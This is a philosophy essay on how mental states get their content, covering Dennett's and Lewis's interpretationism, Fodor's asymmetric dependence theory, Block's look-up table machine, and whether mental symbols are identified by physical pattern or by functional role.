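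Dennett holds that we are free to use the intentional strategy or not, but that whether it works is an objective matter. One might object that interpretationism makes belief depend on how clever the observer is. Martians with a perfect knowledge of physics could predict our movements without mentioning beliefs, just as an engineer can predict a thermostat. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. They could predict each finger movement of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares by telephone, but they wouldn't see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market.

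### Typing by the dispositions of the whole system

An interpretationist assigns beliefs to the whole person, so she doesn't have to sort brain events into "X"s first, as a causal theorist does. Two people share a belief if the best interpretation of each includes it, even if no part of one brain corresponds to any part of the other. The best interpretation depends on how each person is disposed to respond to evidence, including evidence they never receive. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott gives the example of a man who counts as fearing clowns because he would run away from red noses and silly shoes, even though the circus never comes to town.

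For interpretationists, identifying internal representations is a later step, if it happens at all. Dennett says that once the strategy works for a system, we try to interpret some of its internal states as representations, and that only their role in regulating its behaviour could make them representations. Lewis, in a passage Elliott quotes, treats a person's entire system of beliefs and desires as what has content, and leaves open whether it divides into smaller parts with their own contents.

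Dennett also takes account of causal links to the world. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its internal states have very little content of their own. We say that they are about a particular boiler only because the thermostat controls that boiler. As we add eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel, the device would suit fewer and fewer other environments. Dennett thinks that a complex enough system has only one workable interpretation in practice, though others are always possible in principle.

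### Lewis's constraints

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) asks how the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what he believes, desires and means. He imagines an interpreter who knows everything about Karl as a physical system, including his past and the causal laws that govern him, but nothing about his mind or language. Lewis uses the interpreter only as a device, because he wants to know what makes an interpretation correct, not how anyone could discover it.

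Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) argues that we have to work out a speaker's meanings and beliefs together. Suppose Karl points at a fox at dusk and says "hund". Either his word covers foxes and he is right, or it means dog and he is wrong. This is the disjunction problem again, applied to a spoken word instead of a mental symbol.

Lewis proposes six constraints on a correct interpretation:

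- **Charity:** Karl believes what he ought to believe and desires what he ought to desire.
- **Rationalization:** His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his behaviour.
- **Truthfulness:** He and the people he talks to try to speak truly in their language, and expect this of each other.
- **Generativity:** A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- **Manifestation:** The sentences he is disposed to utter normally express what he believes.
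- **Triangle:** His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Davidson's method, as Lewis describes it, starts from the beliefs Karl would express in his own language. Lewis prefers to fix Karl's beliefs and desires first, using only Charity and Rationalization, and to treat his speech at this stage as more behaviour to explain. The theory can then apply to creatures that don't speak.

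Lewis's improved version of Charity requires us to interpret Karl as learning from his experience in roughly the way we learn from ours. Karl therefore needn't agree with us about everything, and we should attribute to him the mistakes we would have made in his place. Rationalization requires that Karl do whatever has the highest expected value, given his beliefs and desires. Elliott stresses that this is an idealisation. Lewis thought that everyday psychology credits people with being reasonable enough, not as rational as possible.

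Some critics object that we would need to know the content of Karl's experiences before we could say what he ought to believe. Elliott replies that Lewis uses the Ramsey-Lewis method to define experiences, beliefs, desires and intentions all at once, so none has to be defined before the others. If that is right, the theory can meet the naturalistic condition even though the constraints contain words such as "believe".

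### The fox at dusk

Suppose the woman who sees the fox calls to it, looks around for its owner and takes a biscuit from her pocket. Then she walks closer, sees the animal clearly, puts the biscuit away and says she made a mistake. All of this makes sense if she likes feeding dogs but not foxes, and at first believed the animal was a dog. Charity supports this interpretation, because we would probably have made the same mistake in the same light. The interpretation doesn't depend on how often foxes have caused her to make that mistake.

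Her change of mind counts against the content *dog or fox*, as role theorists can also say. Naturalness alone would not rule out this content, since dogs and foxes belong to the same family, the canids.

Functional role did not resolve a harder case, in which "X" means "dog, or fox at dusk" and "Y" means "fox in good light". An interpretationist can fit this assignment to the woman's actions by also changing the desires attributed to her. She would then want to feed dogs, and foxes at dusk, but not the same foxes in good light. No one has an intelligible reason to want that, so the ordinary interpretation, on which she mistakes foxes for dogs at dusk, is better.

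The same approach explains why her belief is about the animal and not about the pattern on her retina. She would not offer a biscuit to a film of a dog once she knew it was a film, whereas a good enough film would satisfy her if she wanted only to receive dog-like patterns.

### Deviant assignments

As Wilder points out in discussing language models, we can make any behaviour look rational by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences. We can even construct a deviant assignment of beliefs and preferences that fits every action a person would ever perform, whatever she learned.

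Suppose the woman is deciding whether to sign a will that leaves her money to a home for dogs. An older will leaves it to a sanctuary for foxes. On the ordinary assignment, she wants the money to shelter dogs and believes that signing makes this likely. On the deviant assignment, she wants it to shelter foxes and believes that signing makes that outcome likely.

| | Ordinary assignment | Deviant assignment |
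|---|---|---|
| Value to her of sheltering dogs | 10 | 0 |
| Value to her of sheltering foxes | 0 | 10 |
| Probability that the money shelters dogs if she signs | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability that the money shelters dogs if she doesn't | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected value of signing | 9 | 9 |
| Expected value of not signing | 1 | 1 |

In each case the money shelters foxes if it doesn't shelter dogs. Both assignments imply that she will sign.

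The method is general because an action's expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's probability multiplied by its value. If two outcomes exchange both their probabilities and their values, the terms of the sum change places and the total stays the same. Here the outcomes differ only in what happens after the woman's death, so nothing she could learn or do would distinguish them. Her statement that she is doing it for the dogs doesn't help either, since on Lewis's preferred method we interpret her words only after fixing her beliefs and desires.

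In 1974 Lewis wrote that if someone proved that two assignments could perfectly satisfy all the known constraints, they would have shown that we hadn't found all the constraints. This declaration of faith makes the theory very hard to refute. By the 1980s, as Elliott explains, Lewis accepted that fit with causal roles leaves content badly underdetermined, and used further "principles of humanity" to choose among the assignments that fit.

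These principles create a presumption against three kinds of interpretation. One attributes unintelligible basic desires, such as a craving for a saucer of mud. Another attributes unreasonable expectations, as the deviant assignment does when it has the woman expect a home that has always sheltered dogs to shelter foxes as soon as she dies. The third uses gerrymandered contents in place of natural ones. The standard example of a gerrymandered property is "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. If the woman has always cared about dogs, the deviant assignment has a similar flaw, because it makes her concern switch to foxes at the moment of her death.

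Commentators have focused mostly on naturalness, though Elliott regards it as one factor among several and not an essential one. It is supposed to constrain the content itself, not the thinker or any connection between the two. A causal theorist can reasonably ask why a fact about properties, rather than about the woman, should settle what she is thinking. Elliott compares the constraint to choosing a temperature scale, but this makes the problem worse, because two scales can describe the same temperature, whereas wanting to help dogs and wanting to help foxes are different desires.

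It is also unclear how much weight naturalness should have. The carver who couldn't tell jadeite from nephrite treated them alike, and charity is a reason to think his symbol meant jade, since most of his beliefs about it would then be true. But each mineral is a more natural kind than the two together, so naturalness favours an assignment to just one of them. Elliott would answer that humanity mainly breaks ties among assignments that fit equally well. That may not help with the carver, because these assignments could fit equally well, and two principles of humanity would then conflict.

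Interpretationists can also accept some indeterminacy. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, says that if the best interpretations tie, we may credit Karl with only the attitudes they share or, more boldly, with all those that any of them assigns. Dennett agrees there may be no fact about which of two rival interpretations is correct, but considers the problem negligible in practice for human beings. He borrows a comparison with code-breaking, where a longer message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions. But code-breakers accept only solutions that make sense as language, and without a similar restriction on beliefs and desires, more behaviour would not rule out the deviant assignment.

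### Block's look-up table

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that behaves intelligently for the wrong reasons. A judge types to it for an hour. People could type only finitely many conversations in that time, so a large team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one party replies sensibly. They might choose the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

In one version, the programmers arrange the conversations as a branching tree. The judge's opening sentence selects a branch, and the machine types the reply stored there. Each later sentence from the judge selects a further branch in the same way. The machine answers sensibly whatever the judge types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun. Block extends the example to a robot by arguing that an intelligent being could have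 senses that register only finitely many inputs in a given time.

Block claims only that at least one kind of internal processing is not enough for intelligence. This doesn't require believers to work as we do. He accepts that Martians with very different internal processing could be intelligent, and so could a machine that its designers had equipped to learn and solve problems. He compares the machine in his thought experiment to Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The brilliance of Jones's games comes from the grandmasters.

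An interpretationist could accept that the machine has beliefs, as Dennett's definition seems to require if the strategy predicts the machine's replies well enough. She could add that nobody could build the machine. If the judge had only a thousand sentences to choose from at each of thirty turns, the tree would need 1000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, branches, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So in practice, anything that converses this well must work in some other way. This is a good reason to treat sensible behaviour as evidence of intelligence, but it doesn't answer Block's objection to the claim that intelligence consists only in such behaviour.

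The alternative is to require that beliefs be inner causes of behaviour. Lewis took this position, and Elliott argues that he should not be read as reducing belief to patterns of behaviour. Lewis identified beliefs with physical states that typically play the right causal role in members of a kind. He gives the example of a mass-produced calculator with a state that normally stores a certain number in register 17. A defective calculator in that state still has the number in the register, even if the state doesn't have its usual effects in that calculator. Similarly, Karl may believe that he is a fool because he is in the state that typically plays the role of that belief in people, although the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include it.

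But this requirement may not exclude Block's machine. Lewis applies it first to total states, and the machine's total state is its current position in the tree, which changes with each sentence the judge types and causes the next reply. If some assignment of beliefs and desires to these positions fits the replies, the machine seems to meet the requirement.

To exclude Block's machine, the interpretationist needs a condition on how the total state is organised. When a person believes that there is juice in the refrigerator, a single state presumably helps to explain why she walks to the kitchen, leaves juice off her shopping list and tells a guest to help himself. The programmers wrote the machine's replies one by one, so the replies need have no common cause inside the machine. A condition requiring common inner causes would therefore exclude it. Block says only that the machine's processing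 lacks the necessary "richness", and admits that he can't say exactly what that richness is.

### The disagreement with Fodor

Requiring common inner causes brings interpretationism close to Fodor's view that each belief involves a symbol with its own content. Dennett expects some version of the language of thought hypothesis, which posits such symbols, to prove correct. He reasons that a finite brain that can learn almost without limit must use a very economical system of representation, and human language is the only model we have of one. But he separates the empirical claim that people's behaviour has a pattern we can describe in terms of belief and desire from the empirical claim that a similar pattern inside the brain produces it. He thinks the evidence for the first is beyond doubt, and that the second could be false without affecting the first.

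Lewis also thought the hypothesis plausible but not part of the everyday concept of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that decision theory, too, can derive beliefs from preferences without assuming any internal representation of truth. If neuroscientists found no separate states in the brain corresponding to separate beliefs, Dennett could say that people still have beliefs, whereas on Fodor's view they would not.

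Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, argue that Charity could not be what gives states their content. Even if nothing counts as a belief unless it belongs to a mostly true system, we might still have "shmeliefs", which have the same functional roles and truth conditions as beliefs but could be mostly false. Dennett would have to show that shmeliefs are impossible. He could reply that Fodor and Lepore assume that shmeliefs have truth conditions without saying where these come from. Their objection is therefore only as strong as the case for some other source of content, such as asymmetric dependence.

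Fodor has a better argument, which concerns the explanation of particular actions. Suppose the woman wants both juice and milk, and believes that both are in the refrigerator. Either belief would have been enough to send her to the kitchen, but perhaps only the one about juice did. Fodor can say that one symbol helped cause her walk and the other didn't. Her overall dispositions might be the same whichever belief moved her. An interpretationist who relies on dispositions alone must then deny that there is any fact about which belief it was, and one who accepts such a fact must allow beliefs to be separate causes.

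## Identifying a mental symbol by its physical properties

If the belief about juice sent the woman to the kitchen and the belief about milk didn't, each must involve an inner state with effects of its own. A causal theorist must also be able to recognise such a state when it recurs. In *On a causal theory of content*, Baker (1989) challenged Fodor to explain how. Suppose a cow in poor light makes someone think of a horse. Fodor wants to say that the cow caused a false "horse" token. In words that Mariano quotes, Baker asks: "In virtue of what is this cow-caused token a 'horse'-token?" Fodor can't answer that the token means horse, since that would be circular. In 1991 Baker put the question in terms of laws. If representing cats consists in a law that cats cause tokens of a certain type, Fodor has to specify the type.

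The simplest answer identifies "X" physically, as a pattern of neural firing. The fox caused an "X" on Wednesday because the same neurons fired in the same way as on Monday, when the woman saw a terrier. This answer doesn't mention meaning, so it meets the naturalistic condition.

### Which physical properties count?

Any two brain events differ in some physical respects, so the theorist has to say which respects matter. Aydede (2000), in *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations*, points out that there are a great many physical properties to choose from and that probably not all are relevant.

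Suppose we record five of the woman's neurons and write 1 for a neuron that fires and 0 for one that doesn't. The terrier on Monday produces 11010, the spaniel on Tuesday 11011, and the fox on Wednesday 11000. If we require an exact match, these are three different symbols. If we let one neuron differ, Monday's event matches both of the others, but they don't match each other, since they differ in two neurons. So matching to within one neuron can't be what makes two events the same type, because two events that share a type with a third must share it with each other.

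We could instead choose a standard pattern and count an event as an "X" if it differs from the standard in at most one neuron. If Monday's pattern is the standard, all three events are "X"s, and the fox may have caused an error. If Tuesday's is the standard, the fox didn't cause an "X" at all. We can't justify choosing Monday's pattern by saying that it gives the thoughts their correct meanings.

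Perhaps the brain's physical structure determines how we should sort its patterns into types. If the patterns fall into well-separated groups, each group is a natural candidate for a type. Whether they do is an empirical question, and even if they do, one group could contain what a psychologist would count as two symbols.

Mariano finds a related problem with written words. A causal theorist can't appeal to spelling conventions, since conventions involve intentions, so she must treat a written word as just a shape. The shape "cow" also occurs in "cowage", the name of a plant. Cowage causes people to write "cowage", and therefore the shape "cow", whether or not cows ever cause anyone to write it. Requiring blank space on both sides of the shape would physically exclude the "cow" in "cowage", but firing neurons have no blank spaces around them. If the neurons for "X" also fire as part of a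 larger pattern, the theorist needs a physical reason to deny that an "X" has occurred.

### Block's objection

Block raised another, unpublished objection to physical typing, which Fodor recounts in his 1990 book. English speakers could have used the shape "cow" to mean tree. In a world where they do, trees cause "cow"s and cows don't. The same is true of any other shape, since no shape has to mean what it does. So if asymmetric dependence requires that nothing could cause "cow"s unless cows did, no shape satisfies it.

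Fodor replied that his condition applies only when all else is equal. To reach Block's world, we have to suppose two independent changes, that cows stop causing "cow"s and that trees start causing them. A world with only the first change is nearer to ours, and there neither cows nor trees cause "cow"s. This is why the ranking that Boghossian quotes puts a world where only cows cause "cow"s before any where only other things do.

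This is a good reply to Block. A word can mean cow even though it might have meant tree, and no theory should imply otherwise. Adams and Aizawa reject Fodor's conditions in *"X" means X* (1992), but in *Fodorian semantics, pathologies, and "Block's problem"* (1993) they agree with him that Block's problem doesn't threaten his theory, though they argue that another problem does.

Mariano denies an assumption behind Fodor's ranking of worlds, that nothing except cows already causes "cow"s independently. Suppose Mariano remembers a tree with the letters "cow" carved into its bark, and trees now bring the shape to mind. If cows stopped causing "cow"s, trees would still cause them through that memory, so it takes only one change to reach a world where trees cause "cow"s and cows don't. Fodor could answer that trees as such don't cause the shape, since the effect depends on one carving. But Mariano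 has a simpler example, in which the shape itself is the cause. People who see the word "cow" can copy it, and they could go on copying it even if cows no longer led anyone to write it.

If we measure distance by counting changes, Fodor's ranking fails when a symbol has even one cause that doesn't depend on dogs. Suppose it has *n* such causes. To reach a world where only dogs cause the symbol, we have to break all *n* of these links, and usually others as well. To reach a world where something else causes it and dogs don't, we only have to break the link with dogs. The first world can therefore be nearer only if *n* is 0.

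Brain events have independent causes, as written words do, so the examples of copying and carving are relevant to Fodor's theory even though it applies first to thought.

### Electrodes and drugs

If "X" is a pattern of neural firing, an electrode can cause an "X" by stimulating the right neurons. If a change in the woman's visual system stopped dogs from causing "X"s, the electrode would still work, since it doesn't use her visual system. The electrode law therefore doesn't depend on the dog law, and "X" fails Fodor's condition for meaning dog. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adams and Aizawa suggest that an electrode or a drug could induce essentially any brain event. If so, Fodor's theory assigns content to few or no thoughts.

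Fodor's answer to Block doesn't help here. Block had to add a link between trees and "cow"s, but the woman's neurons are already disposed to fire when a current passes through them, and they keep that disposition when all else is held equal.

Fodor could point out that his condition covers only things that actually cause "X"s. Most people never have an electrode in their brain, so the condition would ignore electrodes for them. But if a surgeon once stimulated the woman's "X" neurons for a second, "X" would fail the condition, and the theory would no longer give her thoughts about dogs any content. A brief pulse of current surely can't have that effect. Neurons also sometimes fire spontaneously. If that ever produces an "X", there is an actual cause that doesn't depend on dogs, even in someone who has never had surgery.

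Robert Rupert's best test theory (1999) also relies on actual causes, but it doesn't require one causal law to depend on another. It covers only symbols for natural kinds, such as biological species and chemical substances. A symbol refers to the kind whose members most efficiently cause it in a given person. Suppose the woman has met 100 dogs, 90 of which caused "X"s, and 20 foxes, 5 of which caused them. The rates are 0.9 for dogs and 0.25 for foxes, so "X" refers to dogs. At the same rates, "X" would still refer to dogs if she had met so many foxes that foxes had caused more "X"s in total.

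The theory excludes electrodes, however reliably they cause an "X", because they are not a natural kind, but LSD probably is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests Rupert could reply that LSD's effects vary, with one dose causing "X", another "Y" and so on, so its rate for "X" is low. This works for someone who takes the drug often. But if the woman takes it once and it causes an "X", its rate is 1, which is higher than the rate for dogs. Rupert could require a minimum number of encounters, but he would then have to justify the number.

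His theory also needs an answer to Baker's question. The encyclopedia illustrates the theory with a table that has a row for each encounter and a column for each symbol. Calculating a rate requires first deciding which brain events belong in which column. If the fox's pattern, 11000, gets its own column, it doesn't add to the number of "X"s that foxes cause.

Another option is to count only causes that act through the sense organs. This excludes the electrode, the drug and the spontaneous firing, and we can state the restriction without mentioning meaning. It's probably the best reply for someone who keeps physical typing. But it restricts the circumstances in which causes count, the strategy Fodor had rejected in his rivals' theories. It also doesn't solve the problem of the retinal pattern.

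If neurons respond to patterns of light, it's also unclear how being a dog, and not just looking like one, can make them fire. *Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols* (2012) finds a difficulty in Fodor's assumption about which properties cause a symbol to occur in a perceiver's brain, and treats this difficulty separately from the problems with asymmetric dependence.

Fodor could also deny that the electrode causes an "X", as he denied that marks made by insects are tree rings. But then he can't hold that an "X" is just a certain pattern of firing, since the electrode causes exactly that pattern. He would have to define an "X" partly by its usual causes or effects, which is functional typing.

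### Two causes and two patterns

Mariano argues that Fodor solved at most half of the disjunction problem. Suppose the woman's brain produces two patterns, and each kind of animal sometimes causes each pattern.

| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Cause it in good light | Sometimes cause it at dusk |
| Foxes | Sometimes cause it at dusk | Cause it in good light |

Mariano calls the familiar disjunction problem, which concerns a single column, the represented-disjunction problem. He adds the representer-disjunction problem, which concerns a single row. Dogs cause both patterns, and the theorist has to explain why pattern 1 represents dogs, rather than pattern 2 or the two patterns together.

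Fodor's condition compares causes of the same symbol, so it applies within a column. It doesn't compare the law that dogs cause pattern 1 with the law that dogs cause pattern 2. Mariano considers three ways Fodor might respond.

Fodor could stipulate that pattern 1 is the relevant symbol. Mariano objects that the theorist would then be imposing the answer, whereas in a naturalistic theory the facts should determine it.

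Fodor could instead add a second condition, requiring within a row that dogs cause other patterns only because they cause pattern 1, and not the other way round. Mariano answers with the case of Mary, whose rare neurological disease stops her from producing one symbol that horses used to cause, although horses still cause another. Similarly, an injury could destroy the neurons for pattern 1 but leave those for pattern 2 intact, so dogs at dusk would still cause pattern 2. This objection is hard to avoid with physical typing, because different neurons can fail independently.

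The remaining response is that pattern 2 doesn't represent dogs because it already represents foxes. Mariano says that this makes the content of one symbol depend on the content of another, whereas Fodor's theory is atomistic, so each symbol must be able to get its content independently of the rest. But Fodor can apply his original condition to pattern 2 without comparing the symbols. If dogs cause pattern 2 only because they look like foxes at dusk, the dog law in that column depends on the fox law, and pattern 2 means fox, whatever pattern 1 means. So if his condition works within each column, it also determines who is making a mistake in this table.

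It doesn't settle which patterns should have a column to themselves. Suppose we treat the two patterns as physical variants of one symbol, "Z", which occurs whenever either pattern does. If dogs stopped causing "Z"s, foxes in good light would still cause them through pattern 2, and if foxes stopped, dogs would still cause them through pattern 1. Neither law depends on the other, so "Z" means neither dog nor fox. It doesn't mean "dog or fox" either, since each animal could go on causing "Z"s after the other had stopped. Fodor's theory therefore gives the woman one symbol for dogs and another for foxes if we use two columns, but a single symbol without any content if we use one, even though her brain and surroundings are the same in both cases.

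A physical theorist can reply that the patterns are plainly different, so they need separate columns. But the sight of a dog may produce one pattern in a person and the sound of barking another. If dogs are the basic cause in both columns, the theory gives her two symbols for dogs. Mariano considers such redundancy intolerable. That seems too strong, since people do have two symbols for one thing, as with "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus". Still, whether she has one symbol or two affects how she reasons. If she has one, her beliefs about the animal she sees and the animal she hears are stored under the same symbol, but if she has two, she may need to learn that both apply to the same animals. The physical difference between the patterns doesn't settle how many symbols she has.

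### Different brains and changing brains

Psychologists and ordinary people generalise about beliefs, saying for example that people who believe something is a dog tend to believe it is an animal. Such a generalisation covers many people, and the same person at different times. Aydede considers it extremely unlikely that two people who believe that snow is white share the belief because their symbols are physically identical, though nobody has disproved this.

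According to the argument from multiple realisation, brain states of different physical types can realise the same mental state. Physical typing can allow for differences in material. Aydede notes that someone can draw the letter "A" in sand or press it into wax, so a shape is a fairly abstract property that different materials can share. Similarly, silicon components could in principle go through the same pattern of activity as a group of neurons. But this doesn't help if two people's brains use different patterns of activity to represent dogs.

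A causal theorist could accept that physical types don't extend across people. She could identify the woman's "X" by one physical pattern and the neighbour's symbol by another, then work out separately what each means. If dogs are the basic cause of both symbols, both mean dog, and the two people share a content. This method is circular only if the theorist uses the shared meaning to decide which brain events are tokens of each symbol.

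One person can have two symbols for the same thing, which creates a difficulty for physical typing. Aydede imagines a community whose members believe that woodchucks are dangerous and groundhogs aren't, although they are the same animals. Each member has two symbols for these animals, and only the "woodchuck" symbol leads them to run away. Within one brain, a physical theorist can tell the symbols apart by their patterns. But if she wants to say that everyone who thinks a woodchuck is near runs away, she has to match one person's "woodchuck" symbol with another's. She can't use reference to do this, because both symbols refer to the same animals, and she can't use patterns if each brain has its own. The obvious way to match the symbols is by what they do, which is functional typing again.

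The same problem can arise in one person over time because brains are plastic, a point Fodor made against selection-based theories. If plasticity changes which neurons respond to dogs, physical typing implies that the woman has a new symbol. Fodor can say that the new symbol also means dog, since his laws only have to hold at a given time. But suppose she learned years ago, using the old pattern, that dogs can't safely eat chocolate, and she applies this when she meets a dog today. If the two patterns are tokens of different symbols, we need to explain why a belief involving the old one guides what she does when the new one occurs.

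We could let a symbol change gradually by counting today's pattern as the same symbol as yesterday's if they differ by at most one neuron. In the toy case, her symbol for dogs could then change from 11011 to 11010 one day and to 11000 the next. But if 11000 was originally her pattern for foxes, her symbol for dogs would now have the pattern her symbol for foxes once had. The present pattern would no longer be enough to identify a symbol, and we would have to trace each symbol's history to tell the two apart.

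### Where physical typing works

These problems are much smaller for a single brain over a short period. If a terrier and a spaniel cause the same pattern a minute apart, we have a reason to count the two events as tokens of one symbol before we know what the symbol means. An experiment could then refute the claim that dogs cause this pattern. If a fox causes the same pattern, we can also ask whether the woman has made a mistake, because classifying the event by its physical properties doesn't settle what the symbol means.

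Electrodes are also useful for studying symbols, although they pose a problem for Fodor's account. A researcher could stimulate the neurons for "X" when no dog is near and see whether the woman reaches for a biscuit or starts looking for an owner. This would let the researcher find out what the pattern does without first deciding what it means.

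## Identifying a mental symbol by its functional role

Functional typing gives a different answer to Baker's question about what makes a token a "horse" token. On this view, the fox caused an "X" on Wednesday because it produced a state with the same role as the states the terrier and the spaniel had produced. It doesn't matter which neurons fired, so the woman could keep the same symbol even if her brain changed, and her neighbour could have it even if his brain used a different pattern.

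A functional theorist has to decide which causes and effects belong to a symbol's role, including whether the role is narrow or wide. A wide role includes links to things such as dogs. It may attract a causal theorist, because she already holds that "X" gets its content from its link to dogs.

### A machine with two wires

We can use a simple machine to see what happens if we build that link into the definition of the symbol. The argument uses Fodor's conditions unchanged, but it doesn't come from him or his critics.

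Suppose that dogs set off one of the machine's sensors and foxes set off the other. A wire runs from each sensor to a unit, U, and when U switches on, an arm holds out a biscuit:

dog → sensor 1 → U → biscuit

fox → sensor 2 → U → biscuit

We have no reason to think the machine makes a mistake when a fox switches U on. If we cut the wire for one animal, the other animal still switches U on. So if "X" is just the physical state of U's being on, neither law depends on the other, and Fodor's conditions give "X" no content.

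Suppose we define "X" by a wide role, so that a state is an "X" if dogs cause states of that kind and those states make the arm hold out a biscuit. While both wires are intact, U's being on fits this definition, so a fox that switches U on causes an "X". If we cut only the dog wire, foxes still switch U on and the arm still holds out a biscuit, but dogs no longer cause the state. By definition, the state is then no longer an "X", so foxes no longer cause "X"s. If we cut only the fox wire, dogs still cause "X"s. The fox law therefore depends on the dog law and not the other way round, so "X" means dog.

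This dependence comes from the definition, not the machine. If the French government moved to Lyon, the evening train to Paris would no longer take people to the capital, although it would still run along the same track to the same station. Only our description of its destination would change. Fodor needs the stronger claim that foxes have their effect only because dogs have theirs, and that claim is false of this machine.

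With other links in the role, the same machine gets other contents. The table considers only the animals as causes and ignores the sensors.

| Animals in the role | Without the dog wire, do foxes cause the symbol? | Without the fox wire, do dogs cause the symbol? | Content on Fodor's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | No | Yes | Dog |
| Foxes | Yes | No | Fox |
| Dogs and foxes | No | No | None |
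| Neither | Yes | Yes | None |

If the symbol's role includes both its link to dogs and its link to foxes, the laws behind them depend on each other, as with the carver who couldn't tell jadeite from nephrite. Fodor's conditions then assign no content, and if we assign one anyway, there is no better candidate than the disjunctive content "dog or fox". To get the content "dog", we have to include the dog link and leave out the fox link, and we need a reason for doing so that doesn't assume the symbol is about dogs.

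Fodor could say that the dog link belongs in the role because the fox link depends on it. This is more plausible for the woman than for the machine, since a fox affects her only by looking like a dog. But the dependence must hold before we define the symbol, so it must concern a state we have identified in some other way, such as by its pattern of firing. If the dependence does hold for that state, we don't need the wide role, and if it doesn't, as Greenberg argues, the wide role can't create it.

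A stricter wide role would require a dog to cause each token of "X", just as the sun has to cause a sunburn. A token caused by a fox would then not be an "X", so the woman would have made no mistake on Wednesday.

Aydede warns in a note that if a symbol's functional role includes things outside the body, sorting symbols by that role can't be free of semantics. In a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Georges Rey defends sorting symbols by their external causes. He argues that if a theory succeeds in reducing meaning to causal relations, sorting symbols by those relations uses nothing a naturalist should reject. We already distinguish thermometers from barometers by what they respond to, and identify Rembrandt's paintings by their origin.

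Rey is right that mentioning dogs in a definition isn't circular. But a painting by Rembrandt usually has one painter, whereas the woman's "X" has many causes, and the theorist has to choose among them. A successful reduction would determine which cause to choose, so the theorist can't use that choice to show that the reduction succeeds.

### Fodor's test for one machine

A narrow role is described without mentioning dogs or foxes, so it leaves open which of them the symbol represents. In 1994 Fodor proposed a narrow test, which Aydede discusses, for tokens that can occur in a single computing machine. Two tokens belong to the same type if replacing one with the other as input would lead to the very same output state in any process the machine can run. Tokens that the machine turns into different outputs also belong to the same type if those outputs already count as the same type.

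By Fodor's test, the three patterns of firing that the terrier, the spaniel and the fox caused are tokens of one symbol if every process in the woman's brain would treat them alike. Unlike matching patterns to within one neuron, this test can't make one pattern match two others that don't match each other. If a process would treat the first and second patterns alike, and the second and third alike, it would also treat the first and third alike.

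The result depends on which processes count. Almost any physical difference between two patterns has some effect in the brain, if only on how much energy the neurons use, so counting every effect would mean typing symbols by their physical properties again. *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* explains how psychologists can limit the relevant effects. They group neural states by the properties that cognitive mechanisms are sensitive to, so two different neural states can realise the same symbol if those mechanisms respond to them in the same way.

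The same paper applies this standard to a brain area that responds to faces. Rupert had suggested that stronger activity in this area means that more face representations are active, each of them distinct. The paper objects that he gives no reason to think that any mechanism treats these supposed representations differently. Counting symbols therefore requires some knowledge of the mechanisms, but not of what the symbols mean.

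One could also use Fodor's test to compare symbols over time. When the woman learns that dogs can't safely eat chocolate, her symbol acquires new effects. But if yesterday's pattern would have the same effects in her brain today as today's pattern, we can count both as tokens of one symbol. This works only until her brain has changed so much that the old pattern no longer has any effect.

The test fails across two people because it requires the very same output state, and the woman and her neighbour share no particular brain states. Aydede considers a looser version, on which two tokens share a type if the two machines would treat them identically in every computational context. But the machines would do this only if they had the same architecture, ran the same program and perhaps stored the same background information. So we would have to assume that two minds work alike in order to show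 that they share symbols.

Fodor wrote in 1980 that we had no account of what makes states of arbitrary computational systems the same kind of state, and that we might have to accept indeterminacy.

### Total role or part of it

Another way to match symbols across people is to look for psychological generalisations that are true of all those people. Aydede distinguishes general rules of inference from generalisations about particular symbols. The general rules are not enough, because they connect every symbol with every other. Anyone who believes that Felix is a cat can infer almost anything else if she also believes a suitable conditional.

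The theorist therefore needs specific generalisations, such as that people who come to believe something is a cat tend to believe it is an animal. To avoid circularity, she must state them without using the meanings of the symbols. When philosophers write that the symbol "bachelor" leads to the symbol "unmarried", the English words make it look as if they have already found a way to pick out the same symbols in everyone.

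Aydede argues that the generalisations would have to meet three conflicting demands. They must be lawlike, hold of many people, and together give each symbol a unique role. The inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" may be lawlike, but there are too few such inferences to distinguish every symbol. The inference from "tiger" to "dangerous" helps to distinguish tigers from other animals, but people could easily have failed to draw it. Even the inference from "star" to "celestial object" apparently fails for ancient Greeks who thought that stars were holes in the celestial spheres.

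If the theorist identifies a symbol by its total functional role, hardly any two people will share it. Suppose that two people have a 99 per cent chance of agreeing about any given inference involving "dog", independently of the others. The chance that they agree about all 200 of 200 such inferences is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. For 1,000 inferences it is about 0.004 per cent.

Fodor and Lepore raised the same problem for theories that identify content with role. Aydede argues that sorting symbols across people by narrow role is the same project as giving them narrow contents, since both use the same generalisations and differ only in terminology. Fodor therefore can't reject role as a theory of content while relying on it to match one person's symbols with another's.

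In 1989 Fodor denied that causal role determines a symbol's type. He said that a token's role, like that of anything else, depends on its surroundings as well as its type. A key that opens one door but not another is still the same key. This is a good objection to typing symbols by their total role, because a new belief can likewise change what a symbol does without making it a different symbol. But Fodor still had to say what does determine the type. Aydede points out that if neither meaning nor role does, physical properties seem to be the only remaining option.

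Besides the problem of sharing, total role creates a problem for asymmetric dependence within one person at one time. To test whether the dog law depends on the fox law, we imagined that the woman could tell foxes from dogs at dusk. This change removes a link between some patterns on her retina and her symbol. If every internal link is essential to "X", she no longer has "X", and dogs cause a slightly different symbol. Breaking the fox law therefore breaks the dog law too, so the dependence is symmetric and "X" doesn't mean dog.

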